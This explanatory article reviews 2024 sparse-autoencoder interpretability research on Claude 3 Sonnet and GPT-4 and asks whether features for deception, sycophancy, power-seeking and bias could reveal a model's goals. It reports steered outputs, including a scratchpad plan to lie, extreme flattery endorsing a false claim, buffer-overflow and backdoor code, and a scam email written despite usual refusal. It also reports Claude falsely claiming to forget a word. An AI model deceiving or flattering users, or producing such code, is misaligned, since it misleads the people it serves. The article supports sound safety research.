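# Deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and bias features found in language models in 2024, and whether they show that model goals can be read

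## Sparse autoencoders, features, and what reading a goal would require

Large language models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4 are neural networks that write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Their developers can record every number the network computes to produce a token, and researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out what those numbers mean. In May 2024, a team at Anthropic broke up the internal activity of one model, Claude 3 Sonnet, into millions of patterns called features (Templeton, Conerly et al., *Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). In June, a team at OpenAI did the same with GPT-4 (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). Some of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet were related to deception, power-seeking, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and bias, which raised the hope that people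 might one day inspect a model's motives directly.

A goal is a lasting tendency to choose actions because they bring about a certain outcome. A motive is the goal that explains a particular action. A salesman who praises a customer's taste may want the sale or just be friendly, and the praise sounds the same either way.

### Why good behaviour leaves the goal open

The standard illustration comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies to reach a coin. In the experiments of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the far right end during training, and the agent became good at the game. When the researchers then moved the coin, the agent ran competently to the end of the level and missed it. Getting the coin and getting to the end had always coincided during training, so nobody could have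 told from the training scores which goal the agent had learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the result and found that agents trained with coins scattered over just the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. But a designer can apply this remedy only after thinking of both goals the agent might learn.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent can behave very differently outside its training conditions. Such a change differs from an ordinary malfunction because the agent can stay coherent and goal-directed.

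Honesty raises the same difficulty. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider a system that answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining, when neither it nor its developers have a measurement of sunshine. Even if all the feedback in training is correct, it fits both a policy of reporting the system's own best estimate and a policy of giving whatever answer a human evaluator would mark as true. The two policies give different answers only when the evaluator would be wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce the honest agent. Such training may still produce honest systems much of the time, because the theorem only rules out a guarantee. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that use more than behaviour, such as those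 that examine the inside of the network.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, the token's state is a list of numbers called the activation, which has thousands of entries in a large model. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. The running total is the residual stream. Templeton and colleagues studied the stream halfway through the model, partly because it is smaller than the layers' internal workspace and so takes less computation to study. They also expected abstract concepts to appear in the middle. Because the stream sums the output of all earlier layers, it also combines the parts of concepts that the network has spread across several of them.

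Single neurons, the individual units inside a layer, are hard to interpret. When Templeton and colleagues inspected a random sample of 50, the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. Part of the reason is that a network that tracks more concepts than it has neurons cannot give each concept its own neuron, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) observes.

So researchers look for directions instead. An activation of *D* numbers is a point in *D*-dimensional space, and under the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in that space. An early sign of this came from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Subtracting "king" from "queen" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "man" from "woman".

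Under the superposition hypothesis, a network can also use more directions than it has dimensions, if the directions overlap somewhat. For example, a plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can represent three concepts with directions 120 degrees apart. If one concept is present at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, and readings along the other two give −0.5, which the network can set to zero. If two concepts are present together, each reads only 0.5. The scheme works as long as few concepts occur at once, as is usual in text. Hardly any sentence concerns both immunology and the Golden Gate Bridge. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small trained networks do this, arranging features in triangles, pentagons and other regular figures, but left open how far the result applies to real networks.

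It is still unclear how much of a model works this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have a direction, from a strong version, that all of them do. Many examples support the weak version, but the strong version has counterexamples, such as language models that represent the days of the week in a circle. A goal, if a model has one, may therefore not be a single direction.

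### How the autoencoder finds its features

Even if the directions exist, researchers don't start with a list of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns such a list. It is a form of dictionary learning, a family of methods that express data as sums of a few items from a learned list. The activation at one token is **x**, a list of *D* numbers, and the autoencoder has *F* features, where *F* is far larger than *D*. Anthropic's largest autoencoder had about 34 million features.

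The encoder computes a strength for each feature *i*:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

The dot product measures how far **x** points along the feature's encoder weights, the bias *b* shifts the result, and ReLU turns anything negative into zero. A feature with a strength above zero is active, or "fires". The decoder holds a direction **d**ᵢ for each feature. It tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the active features' directions, each scaled by its strength, plus a learned constant **b**:

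$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}$$

Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty on the total strength of the active features, weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length of each feature's direction because training could otherwise make the penalty almost zero by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match. In Anthropic's autoencoders, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

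To see what the sparsity penalty does, suppose the activation is (1.2, 1.6), the biases are zero, and the dictionary holds three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The third direction alone, at strength 2, rebuilds the activation exactly. The first two together, at strengths 1.2 and 1.6, also rebuild it exactly. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, but the sparsity penalty is 2λ for the single feature and 2.8λ for the pair, so training favours the single feature.

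The sparse autoencoder favours the diagonal feature because it lowers the training loss, which doesn't show that the model uses that feature. If (1, 0) stood for "French" and (0, 1) for "legal text", the diagonal would stand for "French legal text", and using it would still lower the loss even if the model's later layers handled language and subject matter separately.

The penalty also makes training understate a feature's strength, a problem called shrinkage that both teams discuss. If the diagonal feature's strength drops from 2 to *s*, the error rises to (2 − *s*)² while the penalty falls to λ*s*. Their sum is smallest at *s* = 2 − λ/2, so with λ at 0.4, training settles on 1.8 instead of 2.

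OpenAI's version avoids it by dropping the penalty. The encoder in Gao and colleagues keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero,

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{pre}})\right)$$

and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. In the example, dot products with the three directions give 1.2, 1.6 and 2. With *k* = 1 only the diagonal survives, at its full strength. The drawback is that every token gets exactly *k* features, however much or little is going on in it, which Gao and colleagues themselves thought probably suboptimal. A later design, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own learned threshold so that the count can vary. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) lists it among the leading architectures, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it on the Qwen3 models.

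### Labels, steering and probes

Training produces a set of numbered directions, or features. A feature gets its label from the texts on which it fires most strongly. Templeton and colleagues drew the examples they displayed from each feature's top 20 texts, which for feature 31,164,353 of the largest autoencoder were passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody can read the examples for millions of features, so language models draft most of the descriptions. As a check on four straightforward features, Claude 3 Opus graded about a thousand activations of each from 0 (the description is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations scored well, but weak ones matched the descriptions less closely and, for the bridge feature, included texts about other San Francisco landmarks.

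That check tests only whether the concept is present when the feature fires. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present. Gao and colleagues warn that testing only the former can create an "illusion" of interpretability. Their example is a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word *stop*" scores high on an earlier automated test but is much too broad, and a label such as "deception" could be too broad in the same way. The example texts also came from public collections of web pages, books and similar material, and included none of the assistant dialogues used to finetune Claude. A label therefore describes what a feature responds to when the model reads, and a feature could in principle respond to something reliably and have no further function.

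Steering tests what a feature does in the model. At every token, Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the leftover error, fixed ("clamped") one feature in the reconstruction at a chosen strength, added the error back unchanged, and ran the remaining layers. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed strength, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Interesting effects usually required strengths outside the observed range, but at around a hundred times the maximum, the output typically became nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

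To build a linear probe, a researcher picks a property in advance, collects labelled examples with and without it, and fits weights **w** and a constant *b* so that **w**·**x** + *b* is positive when the property is present. The probe's accuracy depends heavily on which property the researcher picks. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on the board game Othello, where probes for black against white stones were 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require this choice, which is much of its appeal to anyone looking for motives they have not thought of.

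### From a concept to a goal

The philosopher David Chalmers explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) why correct feature labels would not be enough to identify a goal. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition would not reveal the system's attitude to it. If a lending model represents that banks often deny loans to some group, it might believe this or aim to bring it about. Chalmers finds it unclear whether sparse autoencoders capture attitudes such as goals. Probes do no better, because training one to detect goals requires independent information about which goals a system has.

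Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a neural network would hold in its activations, from dormant ones, which it would hold in its weights. Both 2024 autoencoders take activations as input, so they might miss a goal that the current text does not activate.

Researchers disagree about whether a goal is something inside a system that could be found. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes two classic positions. For Daniel Dennett, a system has goals if attributing them lets us predict its actions reliably. For Jerry Fodor, goals are real internal representations that cause the actions. Reading a goal from activations requires something like Fodor's view, which *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) rejects. In its experiment, up to 1,000 small networks were each trained on one of two tasks, and classifiers could not tell from the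 raw weights which task a network had learned. The paper concludes that goals are not directly encoded. This is only weak evidence about language models, because the experiment concerns the weights of tiny classifiers and treats "goal" as a synonym for "task", but it suggests that many different internal structures can serve the same goal.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* also borrows a useful test from earlier work on agents, under which an agent should keep a goal until it achieves the goal or finds it impossible, and then drop it. The study finds that models recompute the goal from the text so far, so the internal signal need not stay constant while the model pursues the goal.

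Templeton and colleagues themselves separated "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". With goals added at the top, this makes a ladder of four steps. For deception they are:

1. Representing the concept. The model's activations distinguish deception from other things, as they would have to for it to summarise a spy novel. A feature that fires reliably on such passages is good evidence.
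2. Being able to act on it. The model can produce deceptive text if something pushes it to, whether a prompt or a clamped feature.
3. Acting on it now. In this conversation, with nobody steering, the model is giving an answer that conflicts with what its own activations encode as true, and its representation of deception helps to produce that answer. Catching this is harder in pure conversation than it would be with a person, because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes, a model that only talks has no separate deeds to contradict its words.
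4. Having it as a goal. Across situations, the model chooses actions because they leave someone with a false belief. It would try another route if one were blocked, and stop once the belief was in place.

People usually lie to achieve some further goal. Even proof that a model is lying would not establish its motive, because it could give the same false answer to please a user, hide a mistake or keep a secret that the developer told it to keep.

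## What was found in Claude 3 Sonnet and in GPT-4

Templeton and colleagues published a label or the most strongly activating texts for most of the Claude 3 Sonnet features that raised the hope of reading the model's motives. For some, they also published what the model wrote when they clamped the feature. That evidence bears on the first two steps of the ladder, representing a concept and being able to act on it. In one further case, the model told a user something untrue without being steered, and the team looked at which features were active just before it did so.

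### Three autoencoders of different sizes

Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet, its mid-sized model, on 4 March 2024, and the team studied the exact version that customers were using that May. They trained three autoencoders on the same middle layer, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. Only about 12 million features in the largest autoencoder fired on a big sample of text. The team named each feature by the rounded size of its autoencoder and a serial number, as in 34M/29589962. All the safety-relevant features come from the smallest or the largest autoencoder.

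An autoencoder's size affects how finely it divides a concept into features. The smallest autoencoder has one feature for San Francisco, while the middle one has two and the largest has eleven, each for something narrower. Larger autoencoders also represent concepts that the smaller ones don't. For example, the two larger ones have a group of features for earthquakes, but the team found no similar group in the same neighbourhood of features in the smallest.

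Many features respond to a concept in several languages. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires strongly on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. Some features also respond to images, although the autoencoders trained only on text. Most features do not closely match any single neuron. The team compared a random subset of features from the smallest autoencoder with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of these features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

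### How the team searched for features

The researchers' main method for finding a particular feature was to write a prompt about the topic, see which features fired most strongly on a chosen token, and read the automatically drafted labels. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five features were for:

- the bridge itself
- the word "bridge" in various languages
- phrases containing "Golden Gate"
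- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- famous landmarks such as Machu Picchu

A single prompt activates features for its wording as well as its subject, and on many prompts the strongest features had to do with syntax or punctuation. The team therefore often compared two sets of prompts, keeping only the features that fired on every prompt about the topic and on none of the prompts about something else. Sometimes they had Claude write the prompts, such as examples of "AIs pretending to be good". To find a feature for insecure code, they fitted a linear classifier to a small dataset of secure and vulnerable programs and looked for the features that best told the two apart.

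In a third method, the researchers started from a feature they already had and looked for others with similar directions. They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Features with similar directions usually have related meanings. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature has features for Alcatraz and the Presidio close by, and features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further out.

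The fourth method, attribution, asks which features contributed to a particular output. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every candidate a score, called a logit. The researchers chose two candidates, A and B, and estimated how much each feature pushed the model towards A over B:

$$a_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\left(\ell_A-\ell_B\right)$$

Here *f*ᵢ(**x**) is the feature's strength, **d**ᵢ is its direction, and the gradient gives the change in the score difference for a small change in the activation. Suppose one feature fires at strength 40 but moves the score difference by only 0.01 per unit, so its attribution is 0.4. Another feature that fires at strength 10 and moves the difference by 0.3 per unit has an attribution of 3, so it matters far more to this choice even though it fires more weakly.

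Attribution is an approximation because it assumes that a feature's effect grows linearly. Ablation is a slower check that involves setting the feature to zero, rerunning the rest of the model and measuring how the scores change. On two example prompts, attribution correlated with the ablation results at about 0.8, while the feature's strength correlated with them at only 0.12.

To complete one of those prompts, the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. That means getting from Bryant to the Los Angeles Lakers, then to California, then to Sacramento. The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. A search for the strongest features would have missed most of this, since the Lakers feature ranked 70th by strength and the California feature 97th. When the researchers asked for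 the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered but the California feature hardly did. They describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked.

### Deception and power-seeking

The paper's main text shows five features under the heading of deception, power-seeking and manipulation. One is named after the treacherous turn, an idea in AI safety in which a system behaves well while it is weak and turns on its overseers once it is strong enough to win.

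| Feature | Label | What the displayed texts are about |
|---|---|---|
| 34M/29589962 | Treacherous turns | A bait-and-switch by a company's new owner; a platform that brings in advertising once it dominates its market; a prosecutor who can go back on a promise after a confession |
| 34M/24580545 | Biding time, hiding strength | A man who wants retribution but holds his peace for nearly ten years; an army that is not yet strong enough; characters waiting for the right moment for revenge |
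| 1M/268551 | Secrecy or discreetness | Black-ops missions; a donation under a pseudonym; secret court orders |
| 34M/21750411 | Influence and manipulation | Staying on your boss's radar; getting into people's heads; winning a man's heart through his stomach |
| 34M/18151534 | Self-improving AI | Forum posts and dialogue about machines that can program better machines |

Only the last of these five features has texts about AI among its displayed examples. The other four respond most strongly to text about people and companies, often in what looks like film dialogue.

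An appendix lists about 90 more or less safety-relevant features, with short descriptions that Claude mostly wrote. Ten are grouped under deception and social manipulation. They include features for people fooling or tricking others, institutions misleading the public, getting close to someone for an ulterior motive, seeming benign while being dangerous, and people lying about what they have done. The treacherous-turn feature also appears here, described as "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event". Oddly, the group also includes a feature for text that expresses an opinion or takes a stance.

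Seven features are grouped under power-seeking. They cover expressions of a desire to seize power; world domination and the wish for supreme control; villainous plots to take over the world; political revolution; betrayal among friends; traps and surprise attacks; and harm and abuse.

Another group of eleven features concerns the dangers of AI. It includes features for an AI that becomes sentient and revolts, an AI that pursues an instrumental goal with disregard for human values, and *Universal Paperclips*, a game in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips. Another feature in the group is described as "Optimization, agency, goals, and coherence in AI systems", and another is for discussion of how AI must not harm humans. The appendix lists features for spying, understanding a hidden meaning and suddenly feeling uneasy under the heading of situational awareness. In AI safety, that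 term usually means a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is under test.

The researchers write that the five features in the main text seem to cause the corresponding behaviour, and illustrate this with the secrecy feature. They gave the model a scratchpad, a space to write out its reasoning before answering, and clamped the feature at five times the highest strength observed in ordinary text. (All multiples in this section are of that maximum.) In the scratchpad, Claude wrote a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (2024), remarked that the model had no other reason to lie, and compared the scratchpad to a voice-over for a very slow audience.

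In another appendix, the team reports that they could also usefully steer the model with a feature related to self-improving AI. The paper includes no steered output for the features related to treacherous turns, biding time or the desire to seize power, and for the last it gives only the one-line description.

### Sycophancy

The paper presents three features related to sycophancy. One is for empathy of the "yeah, me too" kind and activates most strongly on lines such as "I'm an orphan too" and "I have braces, too". Another is for sarcastic praise, mostly from people being rude to each other on internet forums, such as a user who tells another that their talent is wasted there. The third, 1M/847723, is for sycophantic praise. It activates on flattery of the powerful, such as a toast to the "greatest, and most popular Emperor Nero" and a servant who assures his master that his wisdom is unquestionable.

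The steering experiment used this third feature. A user tells Claude that they have come up with a new saying, "Stop and smell the roses", and asks what it thinks. Without steering, Claude replies that the saying is a well-known idiom that goes back to at least the 1800s, explains what it means, and adds that it is a good one even though the user didn't invent it.

When the team clamped the sycophantic praise feature at five times its maximum, Claude no longer corrected the user. It called the user's "new saying" brilliant and insightful and predicted that it would enter the annals of history. It ended by calling the user "an unmatched genius" and saying it was humbled in the user's presence.

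The steered reply is warmer than the normal one, and it goes along with a false claim that Claude had corrected a moment earlier, which is the part of sycophancy that worries people most. However, its tone is much closer to that of the courtiers in the feature's example texts than to the mild agreement users usually get from a chatbot.

The team mentions in an appendix that they also steered the model successfully with a feature for agreement. They give no steering results for the empathy or sarcastic praise features.

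### Bias and hateful speech

Templeton and colleagues found many features for racism, sexism, slurs and other hateful material. They left the example texts out of the main paper because they were so offensive, and the appendix gives only descriptions. The features include ones for gender stereotypes, texts that link Muslims with terrorism, racist claims about crime, and whether women should hold positions of power. Three others are political and cover support for Donald Trump, criticism of the left and criticism of the right. Anthropic later ran a separate steering study on the social and political features from this set.

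For the main text, the researchers chose a milder example, feature 34M/24442848, which they call "gender bias awareness". It fires on discussion of which jobs men and women do. One of the texts that activate it most strongly notes that female nurses outnumber male nurses by roughly ten to one in the United States, and another notes that most schoolteachers are women while most professors are men.

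Asked to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and", Claude normally offered five versions, three with "she" and two with "he". With the feature set to five times its maximum, Claude answered that people typically complete the sentence with a feminine pronoun, and both of its examples did so. It then explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated profession, that there are many male nurses, and that calling nurses "she" shows how gender stereotypes affect the way people talk about jobs.

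The steered answer therefore contains both the stereotype and a comment on it. This fits the feature's example texts, in which people discuss gender imbalances at work rather than just assuming them.

Clamping the hateful features also made the model write hateful screeds, though the team points out that this doesn't mean it would do so in normal use. In the most extreme case, they clamped a feature for hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum activation, and Claude alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for having written it. It called its own words "racist hate speech from a deplorable bot" and said that it should be eliminated from the internet.

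The researchers found this unnerving, partly because of the abuse and partly because the self-criticism suggested to them "an internal conflict of sorts". They also said the experiment in a sense forced the model to do something it had been trained to resist strongly. Mowshowitz had not predicted the result but thought it made sense given how Anthropic had finetuned the model.

### Unsafe code, scam emails and refusals

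One of three features that concern computer code, the unsafe code feature (1M/570621), fires on security vulnerabilities and on images of people getting past security measures. The team asked Claude for a short C program that copies the text "Hello, World!" into a new block of memory. The text has 13 characters, but C marks the end of a text with an extra byte, so the copy needs 14. Claude's program normally reserves 14 bytes and releases them afterwards. With the feature set to five times its maximum, the program reserved 13 and never released them. Copying the text then writes past the end of the reserved memory, a well-known security flaw called a buffer overflow.

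The second feature, 1M/1013764, responds to errors in code. It fires on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fires on errors that aren't typos, such as division by zero. When the feature was clamped at three times its maximum activation, the model invented an error message for a correct program. Given a faulty program, with the feature clamped at minus five times its maximum, the model produced the output the program would have given without the bug.

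The third feature is for backdoors, hidden ways into a system. When the team clamped it, Claude wrote a program that opened a network port and sent user input to it, with "backdoor" in a variable name. The feature also activates on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside.

Other features concern crime and dangerous information, including scam emails, biological weapons, nuclear enrichment and the making of illegal drugs. Claude ordinarily refuses to write an email asking someone to send money, because this could be fraud. When the team clamped a feature for scam emails at ten times its maximum, Claude wrote the email. It asked the recipient to transfer $1,000,000 immediately and promised to repay it with interest.

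The researchers used attribution to find which features contributed to a refusal. They gave the model a request for instructions on making methamphetamine and started its reply with "I". The feature that contributed most to the next word being "cannot", and so helped the model refuse, was a general feature for harm, active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse.

### The request to forget a word

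In the experiments so far, the researchers made the model misbehave by steering it. For a case study in detecting deception, they wanted a prompt that Claude would reliably answer untruthfully without steering. They found that when a user asks Claude to forget a word, it replies that it has done so.

It can't have done that. Claude is a transformer, a type of network that can't delete a word from a conversation in progress. The word stays in the text the model is working from and can affect every later token.

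It is debatable whether this counts as deception. Mowshowitz at first found it strange to treat the answer as a fault, because he thought Claude should go along with such a request. Another commentator, Davidad, pointed out that the answer was obviously dishonest. Mowshowitz agreed, but said it was the dishonesty of playing along with a social fiction.

The team next looked at the features that were active immediately before Claude's final reply. They picked out 1M/284095, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas. The texts that activate it most strongly are about people who can't decide, such as a man "in a terrible quandary", someone who is "so torn", and a computer hobbyist with mixed feelings about a court case. The team had also mapped the features with the most similar directions. Some concern balancing trade-offs, others concern opposing principles and legal conflict, and a more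 distant group concerns emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt. None of the texts or neighbouring features that the paper describes is about lying.

They clamped this feature at twice its maximum before the final reply. Claude then revealed the word it was supposed to have forgotten and explained that it could not actually forget information. Most of the other experiments needed three to ten times the maximum.

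A different feature had the same effect. When the researchers clamped 1M/560566, which represents openness and honesty, Claude also gave an accurate answer.

In the case study, the researchers found a feature for conflict and turned it up. They later gave internal conflict as an example of something they might not have thought to build a linear probe for. In their account of the case study, they don't mention any of the ten features from the deception group, either as active before the false answer or as something they tried to turn down.

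The case study also doesn't explain what the feature was doing in the normal conversation, where it was already active but the model still gave the false answer. The model told the truth when the feature was set to twice its maximum. The paper doesn't report the result of setting the feature to zero, which would have shown whether the model's usual reply depended on it.

### What fires when a user asks the model about itself

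Several features, many of them related to dialogue or chatbots, fire across a wide variety of conversations with an assistant, although the autoencoders were not trained on such conversations. Feature 1M/80091 does so most reliably. In ordinary text, it fires on exchanges between labelled speakers, such as job interviews and dialogue between game characters, and on the word "assistant".

The researchers suspected that this feature is important to the character Claude adopts as an assistant. To test this, they clamped it at minus two times its maximum and asked the model who it was. Normally Claude says that it is an artificial intelligence created by Anthropic and describes its role. The steered model said, "I am a person who is here to help you."

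They also looked at what happens without steering when a user asks Claude about itself. They used four questions:

- "What is it like to be you?"
- "What's going on in your head?"
- "How are you doing?"
- "How do you feel?"

As a contrast, they asked about the day's weather and excluded every feature that fired on that question. They then listed the twelve remaining features that fired most strongly across the four questions.

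The top feature is for people who say "I'm fine", or give another positive but insincere answer, when asked how they are. The next is for ghosts, souls and angels. Two are for robots and androids, one of them specifically for machines that people call "he" or "she". Another is about an artificial intelligence becoming self-aware, escaping human control and threatening humanity's existence. One is for being trapped or confined, as if in a bottle, and one is for characters in a story who realise that they are fictional.

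Other features on the list are less dramatic. One fires on statements that machines lack consciousness, emotions or moral agency, and another on text about employees doing their job in a service role. The last three fire on first-person words such as "I" and "me", on quotation marks and reported speech, and on negation.

The paper concludes that the model's representation of itself as an AI assistant draws on common tropes about AI and is heavily anthropomorphised. It adds that a feature for dangerous AI doesn't imply malicious goals, since the model might use the feature to tell a user that it has been trained to be harmless.

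None of the four questions is about what Claude wants. The team's list of future work includes finding out which features activate in response to questions about Claude's goals and values, and studying a model deliberately trained to secretly misbehave.

### What OpenAI reported about GPT-4

OpenAI published its results on 6 June 2024, sixteen days after Anthropic. Gao and colleagues had trained autoencoders of various sizes. The largest had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. They chose a layer five sixths of the way through the network, later than the one Anthropic used. They reasoned that a layer near the end should contain many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next token.

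In all their experiments, the model read text in pieces of 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words. The researchers thought this might be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

OpenAI's announcement *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) displays a feature for things, and especially people, being flawed. In one example text, a parent writes that everyone has terrible days as well as wonderful ones. In another, a programmer says that every system for building real software has flaws. Two passages are religious, one about putting hope in the wrong places and one about churches that are not free from human corruption. The last example is an odd fit because it praises the perfection of human vision.

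The paper describes the GPT-4 features only briefly. They tended to be more complex than those in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Some respond to the same concept in several languages, and others respond to technical concepts such as algebraic rings, a type of mathematical structure.

Anthropic found features for deception, sycophancy and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but OpenAI reported none of these in GPT-4. Readers can easily merge the two results into one finding about both models, because the companies announced them close together and used similar methods.

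OpenAI's paper has a short passage on safety-relevant features in an appendix, but these features came from GPT-2. The team used an autoencoder with 131,072 features, with 32 active on each token, and searched it by attribution. They wrote a prompt by hand, chose next tokens to explain and others to compare them with, and ranked the features by strength times gradient, much as Anthropic had done. They quickly found features for profanity and for child sexual content this way.

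The researchers also tried clamping these features. When they set the profanity feature to negative values, GPT-2 swore significantly less, though it still copied some profanity from the prompt. The paper describes no such steering experiment on GPT-4.

The paper switches between the two models, so readers can easily miss which one a given result belongs to. According to a footnote, the results were either similar for both models or came from only one.

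OpenAI's closest test of the GPT-4 features on honesty or ethics was a set of 61 classification tasks. For each task, the researchers searched all the features for the one that best predicted the correct label. Most tasks concerned things like the language of a text, a person's occupation or the presence of a common phrase. But the set also included TruthfulQA, a collection of questions designed to draw out popular falsehoods, along with four tasks on moral judgement and a collection of toxic comments. On average, the best features predicted the labels better than the best single entries in GPT-4's raw activations. OpenAI reported this as a measure of the autoencoder's quality and didn't present any of the winning features as one for honesty or deception.

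The version of the paper published at the ICLR conference in 2025 adds no deception, sycophancy or power-seeking features from GPT-4. The autoencoder may still contain some, since Gao and colleagues described only a handful of its 16 million features. OpenAI also released a public viewer for the features.

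## The hopeful view: features as a way to inspect motives

Templeton and colleagues were interested that people could find large numbers of features for things like deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, and could intervene on them. They did not find the existence of these features surprising, because the model was trained on human writing, which includes many stories of betrayal. They hoped that in the long run developers might "reliably know whether a model is being deceptive or lying to us".

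Developers can't establish a model's motives just by asking it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares this to asking people whether they are terrorists. Their answers might tell you something, but you couldn't rely on them.

### The argument in five steps

Nobody at Anthropic set out the whole argument in one place. Its parts are in the paper and in the company's announcement of 21 May 2024, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*:

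1. A model that the public uses has features for deception, power-seeking and other worrying concepts.
2. Once an autoencoder exists, researchers can find the relevant features quickly and cheaply, including some they hadn't thought to look for.
3. These features affect what the model writes.
4. They also work on material very different from the text the autoencoder trained on.
5. So an inspector who watched the features could in time tell what a model is up to, even when its behaviour looks harmless.

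In May 2024, Anthropic reported finding understandable features in a large language model. Eight months earlier, it had found them in a model with a single layer, and it was unclear whether the method would work on much bigger models. The best-known features are hand-picked, so Templeton and colleagues also tested 100 features and 100 neurons chosen at random. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each and then used it to predict activations on text it hadn't seen. By this measure, the features were significantly more interpretable on average than the neurons.

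The team argued that a developer needs to train an autoencoder only once to get millions of features. After that, one or a few well-chosen prompts were typically enough to find the features for a given concept, whereas a linear probe can require a new set of examples for each concept.

The researchers also tried to build probes from the same few prompts that had led them to a feature. They subtracted the activations on the negative examples from those on the positive examples and treated the difference as a direction. They could not tell what any of these directions represented by looking at the texts that activated them most strongly. Most of the directions also failed to steer the model as expected, even where the feature had succeeded. The comparison puts probes at a disadvantage because they are usually built from far more examples, and the team said it was still unclear whether features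 had a compelling advantage in practice.

The search takes little computation, but it covers only the features already in the autoencoder. Anthropic estimated that finding all of the model's features with the methods of the time would take vastly more computation than training Claude did.

An inspector who uses probes can check only for motives they have already thought of. The autoencoder finds features without being told what to look for, which Templeton and colleagues expected to be particularly important for safety. They gave the internal-conflict feature from the "forget a word" experiment as an example.

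The evidence for the third premise comes from steering. Anthropic concluded from it that features "causally shape the model's behavior" and are probably "a faithful part of how the model internally represents the world". One of the team's better examples, feature 1M/697189, is unrelated to safety. It fires on the names of functions that add numbers in computer code. It even fires on a function that adds only by calling another function, so it can't just be responding to a plus sign.

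The team then gave Claude a function that multiplies and asked what it returns for 1 and 2. Claude normally answers 2. With the addition feature clamped at five times its maximum, Claude answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

This is about as close as the 2024 results come to showing what a model is doing with a text rather than what the text is about. If Claude has a feature for "this function adds", it might plausibly have one for "I am misleading this user". Templeton and colleagues also report that steering can change the model's "stated goals", though these are only the goals that appear in the model's answers.

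Anthropic concluded from its sycophancy experiment that the feature's presence doesn't mean that Claude will be sycophantic, "but merely that it could be".

### A "test set for safety"

The hope of catching a model that hides its motives depends most on the fourth premise. In machine learning, a model can do well on its training examples by memorising them. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training, called a test set, and use them to check whether the model has learned anything more general.

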